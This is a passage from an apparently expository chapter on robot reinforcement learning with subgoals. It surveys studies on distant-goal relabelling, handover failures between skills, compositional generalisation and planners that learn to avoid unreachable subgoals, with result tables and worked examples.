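Training on distant goals, an obvious remedy, can weaken an agent's control over nearby ones. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on simulated manipulation tasks, most of which involved moving two to four cubes, and varied how far ahead in the recordings the relabelled goals lay. In the test, their oracle planner always requested subgoals a fixed distance ahead, so every policy faced equally hard subgoals. Cloned policies trained on more distant goals did far worse. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also declined, but less.

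The explanation is that a distant goal reveals less about what to do now. If the data collectors choose each action from the current state alone, then for any later times k′ > k,

I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊ₖ′ | Sₜ) ≤ I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊ₖ | Sₜ).

A more distant future state never provides more information about the current action than a nearer one does, and it often provides less. For example, demonstrators may move the same objects in different orders, or correct an early mistake, and still finish with the same arrangement.

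A network trained on many uninformative goals seems to learn to respond less to goals in general. Zhou and colleagues measured how much small changes in the goal and in the state altered the chosen action. As the training goals became more distant, the goal had less influence relative to the state, even when the goal was nearby. Adding random states from the dataset as goals had the same effect and lowered success for every algorithm they tested. Random goals are common in temporal-difference learning, where they can help with stitching despite this drawback.

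Their remedy uses a policy trained only on nearby goals as a teacher. A second policy trains on goals at all distances and also learns to match how the teacher's actions change when the state changes slightly. This improved performance across 16 simulated environments, especially in tasks with several objects.

### Arriving in the wrong state

When a subgoal specifies only the robot's position, an agent can reach it in many ways, some of which make the next subgoal hard or impossible to reach. The delivery robot might drive to a doorway as fast as possible and arrive facing the door frame, with no room to turn.

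Suppose reaching a subgoal after n steps is worth 0.95ⁿ. The robot can reach the doorway in 10 steps and get stuck, or reach it in 12 steps facing the right way and get to the next subgoal 10 steps later.

| Route | Value of the doorway alone | Value of both subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then stuck | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Slower, then onward | 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54 | 0.95¹² + 0.95²² ≈ 0.86 |

An agent that values only the current subgoal will choose the fast route and get stuck. It has followed the request correctly, and longer training on that objective would only make it more likely to choose this route.

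Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, tested this with three kinds of agent. One received only the final goal, one received only the current subgoal, and one received the next two subgoals, with a reward for reaching each. All used the same learning algorithm with hindsight relabelling, and an expert planner supplied good subgoals. The four tasks were:

- *Car*: steer a car that always moves forward at the same speed and gets stuck if it hits a wall.
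- *Ball*: push a fast ball through a winding maze, braking before the turns.
- *Cart*: move a cart to a target position and keep it there while balancing a pole.
- *Humanoid*: walk to a target position without falling over.

The table gives average success rates over 50 training runs.

| Task | Final goal only | Current subgoal only | Next two subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 86% | 20% | 100% |
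| Ball | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Cart | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Humanoid | 0% | 0% | 46% |

In the car task, the agent did much worse when it received one subgoal at a time than when it received none. In the hallway, it had no information about whether the next turn was left or right, so it couldn't position the car for that turn. The humanoid sometimes reached its first subgoal with such a wide step that it lost its balance.

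In the other two tasks, success rates don't capture the whole problem. The ball agent with one subgoal reached each subgoal at high speed and then bounced off the walls, so it needed 510 steps on average to reach the final goal, compared with 335 for the agent with two subgoals. In the cart task, the agent with one subgoal slowed down before each subgoal because its training had rewarded it for stopping at its goal.

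Giving the agent a more distant subgoal alongside the current one didn't help. The humanoid's success rate fell from 46% to 18% when the third subgoal replaced the second, and to 0% when the final goal did. The agents' value estimates became less accurate as the additional goal moved further away, and the agents had less experience of reaching such goals, though an ideal learner could use the final goal to prepare for the whole route.

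These results depend on a planner that always supplies feasible subgoals, and Serris and colleagues didn't tune the algorithm separately for each agent. They point out that handovers between subgoals matter little for the simulated ant, because its body is stable however it reaches a subgoal. The ant's success in long mazes is therefore weak evidence that other robots can follow long sequences.

### Familiar subtasks in a new combination

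In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent could combine separately trained subtasks. They trained a simulated arm to push two cubes to target positions and, as a separate task, to stack one cube on another. They then had it push one cube into place and stack the other on top. The agent received the targets for both cubes at once, so it had to work out the order itself.

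An ordinary network succeeded more than 35% of the time on each training task but only 5% of the time on the combination. If the two parts had been independent and as hard as the training tasks, it would have succeeded at least 12% of the time. A network with *self-attention* succeeded 60% of the time on the combination. It pairs each object with its own target and then models how the objects affect each other, whereas the ordinary network receives all the positions and targets as one list and has to learn from data which target belongs to which object.

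Zhou, Kumar and colleagues also tried a hand-written controller that called a separate policy for each subtask, and it did about as well as the self-attention network on the push-and-stack test. But finishing one subgoal could undo another, for example when the arm knocked one cube off the table while pushing another. *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati and colleagues, 2026) combined subgoals with networks that represent objects separately, and its agents generalised to longer tasks and more objects.

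### Do robots keep their skills in a sequence?

The handover problem persists in large pretrained models. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, trained π0.5 on household skills in the BEHAVIOR-1K simulator. They first tested each skill from a state where a human demonstrator had started it.

| Skill | Successes from a clean start |
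|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in | 11 of 13 |
| Place on | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

A planner then called the same skills one after another on ten household tasks, with three attempts per task. A vision-language model checked each result and could make the robot retry. On average, the robot completed only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan, and it almost never finished a task.

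Ordinary failure rates don't seem large enough to explain this. Across all the skills, the robot succeeded in 90 of 104 trials from clean starts. If every step of a 12-step plan succeeded at that rate and the first failure ended the attempt, the robot would complete about 44% of the plan on average. On the three tasks with 12-step plans, it completed 10%, even though it could retry. The comparison is rough because the plans use the skills in different proportions and the two tests measured success differently. But both tests used the same scenes, so unfamiliar rooms can't explain the gap.

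Rui and colleagues call one cause a *semantic handoff* failure, in which a skill meets its own success condition but leaves the robot unable to start the next one. For example, the robot may stop where it can see a can but can't reach it, or open a door and lose sight of the next object. Requiring the robot to stop within arm's reach exposed 12 more such failures and led to 25 more attempts to move closer. The robot then succeeded at turning on a radio. This did not fix the most common problem, which was that the skill itself failed when it started from a state another skill had produced.

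In a simpler setting, *Long-VLA* (2025) also finds lower success on the same CALVIN subtasks in continuous sequences than from familiar starts. Some of the states that earlier subtasks leave behind may never have occurred in training, so the shift can involve more than a new pairing of a familiar start with a familiar goal.

According to *LodeStar* (2025), earlier work dealt with handovers between skills mainly by training each skill to start from the states where the previous one ended, or by training neighbouring skills so that the end states of one matched the start states of the next. *SkillWeave* (2026) instead adjusts the end of a skill while the robot is running. The policy generates several possible movements, and the robot chooses the one that brings it closest to the states in which demonstrations of the next skill began. The search stops after a fixed number of steps in case the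 robot can't reach such a state.

A handover can also fail because the robot acts on outdated information. When a subtask ends, the system in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) discards its planned movements, locates the relevant objects again, and starts a new visual history. With these location cues and recent images as inputs, it scored 7.35 on long tasks, compared with 2.99 for a competing system, but this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the handover.

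### Subgoals that the agent can't reach

In the examples so far, the planner has mostly requested feasible subgoals. A learned planner may also request a place behind a wall or beyond the agent's abilities, and hindsight relabelling can hide the mistake. If the robot gets stuck in the corridor on the way to the nursery, and the algorithm relabels the corridor as the subgoal the planner chose, the planner never learns that the nursery was a bad choice.

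Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, keep relabelling out of the planner's training. Their system divides the environment into a grid of landmarks, and the low-level policy follows a route of waypoints to each subgoal. The planner's training data then contain three kinds of record:

- *Success*: the agent reached the subgoal, so the planner receives the reward collected on the way and the episode continues.
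- *Failure*: the agent didn't reach the subgoal, so the planner receives no reward and the episode ends.
- *Partial success*: after a failure, the algorithm also stores the last waypoint the agent did reach, as if the planner had requested it.

The partial successes still credit the planner with a subgoal it didn't choose, but the record of the failed request remains. Ending the episode also penalizes unreachable subgoals, because the agent loses every later reward.

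The system also learns to avoid places where the agent often fails. If d is the ordinary cost of moving to a waypoint and f is the share of visits to the area around it that ended in failure, the new cost is

d × max(1, 5f),

with the scaling factor of 5 that worked best. A failure rate of 20% or less changes nothing, while a rate of 60% triples the cost. The agent will then take a detour if there is one, but it can still go through a dangerous bottleneck if that is the only route.

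Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, in which an ant moved through mazes or an arm reached around walls. The method did better overall than seven others, most clearly in tasks with intermediate objectives. In the hardest ant task, the agent had to collect two keys in order before going to the final goal, and the planner learned to do this with three subgoals. When the researchers restored ordinary relabelling for the planner, the planner didn't learn the task at all.

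The benefit is smaller when the route is short. In an earlier version of the study, Hwang and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed to reach 60% success. In a small maze with a bottleneck, their method needed 432 and its closest competitor needed 425. In a task with one key, their method needed 1,658, and neither of the two competitors reached 60%.

In these experiments, the planner and the policy were trained and tested in the same environment. The planner learns from the failure records what the agent can do in that environment, and those records may be wrong after a distribution shift. If someone locks a door after training, a planner that has stopped learning will keep planning routes through it.
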